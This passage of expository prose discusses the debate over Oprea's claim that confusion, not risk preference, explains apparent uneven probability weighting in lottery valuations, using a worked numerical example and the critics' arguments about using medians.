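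Confusion can make weights look uneven because answers have a lowest and a highest possible value. Suppose 70% of a group correctly value a mirror that pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, and the other 30% give random answers between $0 and $25, which average $12.50. The group's average is then $5.50, more than twice the right answer. For a mirror that pays 90% of $25, or $22.50, the average is $19.50, which is too low. The group seems to overvalue small shares and undervalue large ones, although nobody does so systematically. The median answer is correct in both cases.

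For this reason, the two sides have argued about medians. Oprea replied that the critics' median results would change if the data were slightly different, and that medians represent the overall pattern badly. Simonsohn (2025) defended using medians in *"Complexity" 2*. Oprea also says that some criticisms address claims he didn't make, and that he argued that complexity influences how people value lotteries. In a shorter reply, he adds that he was asking what prospect theory describes, not rejecting it as a description of behaviour. Another critic accepts his data but thinks they support prospect theory, because people could be weighting chances unevenly for the same reasons they misjudge shares of a sum.

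If Oprea is right, the measured curves partly reflect people's difficulty with a calculation, and defenders of uneven weights can't cite them as evidence that people care about risk in this way. Even if his critics are right that people who understand the task still weight chances unevenly, those weights could be a mistake of another kind. Someone can understand exactly what a 10% chance of $25 is and still change her mind when she sees Savage's table, which neither Oprea nor his critics showed to participants.
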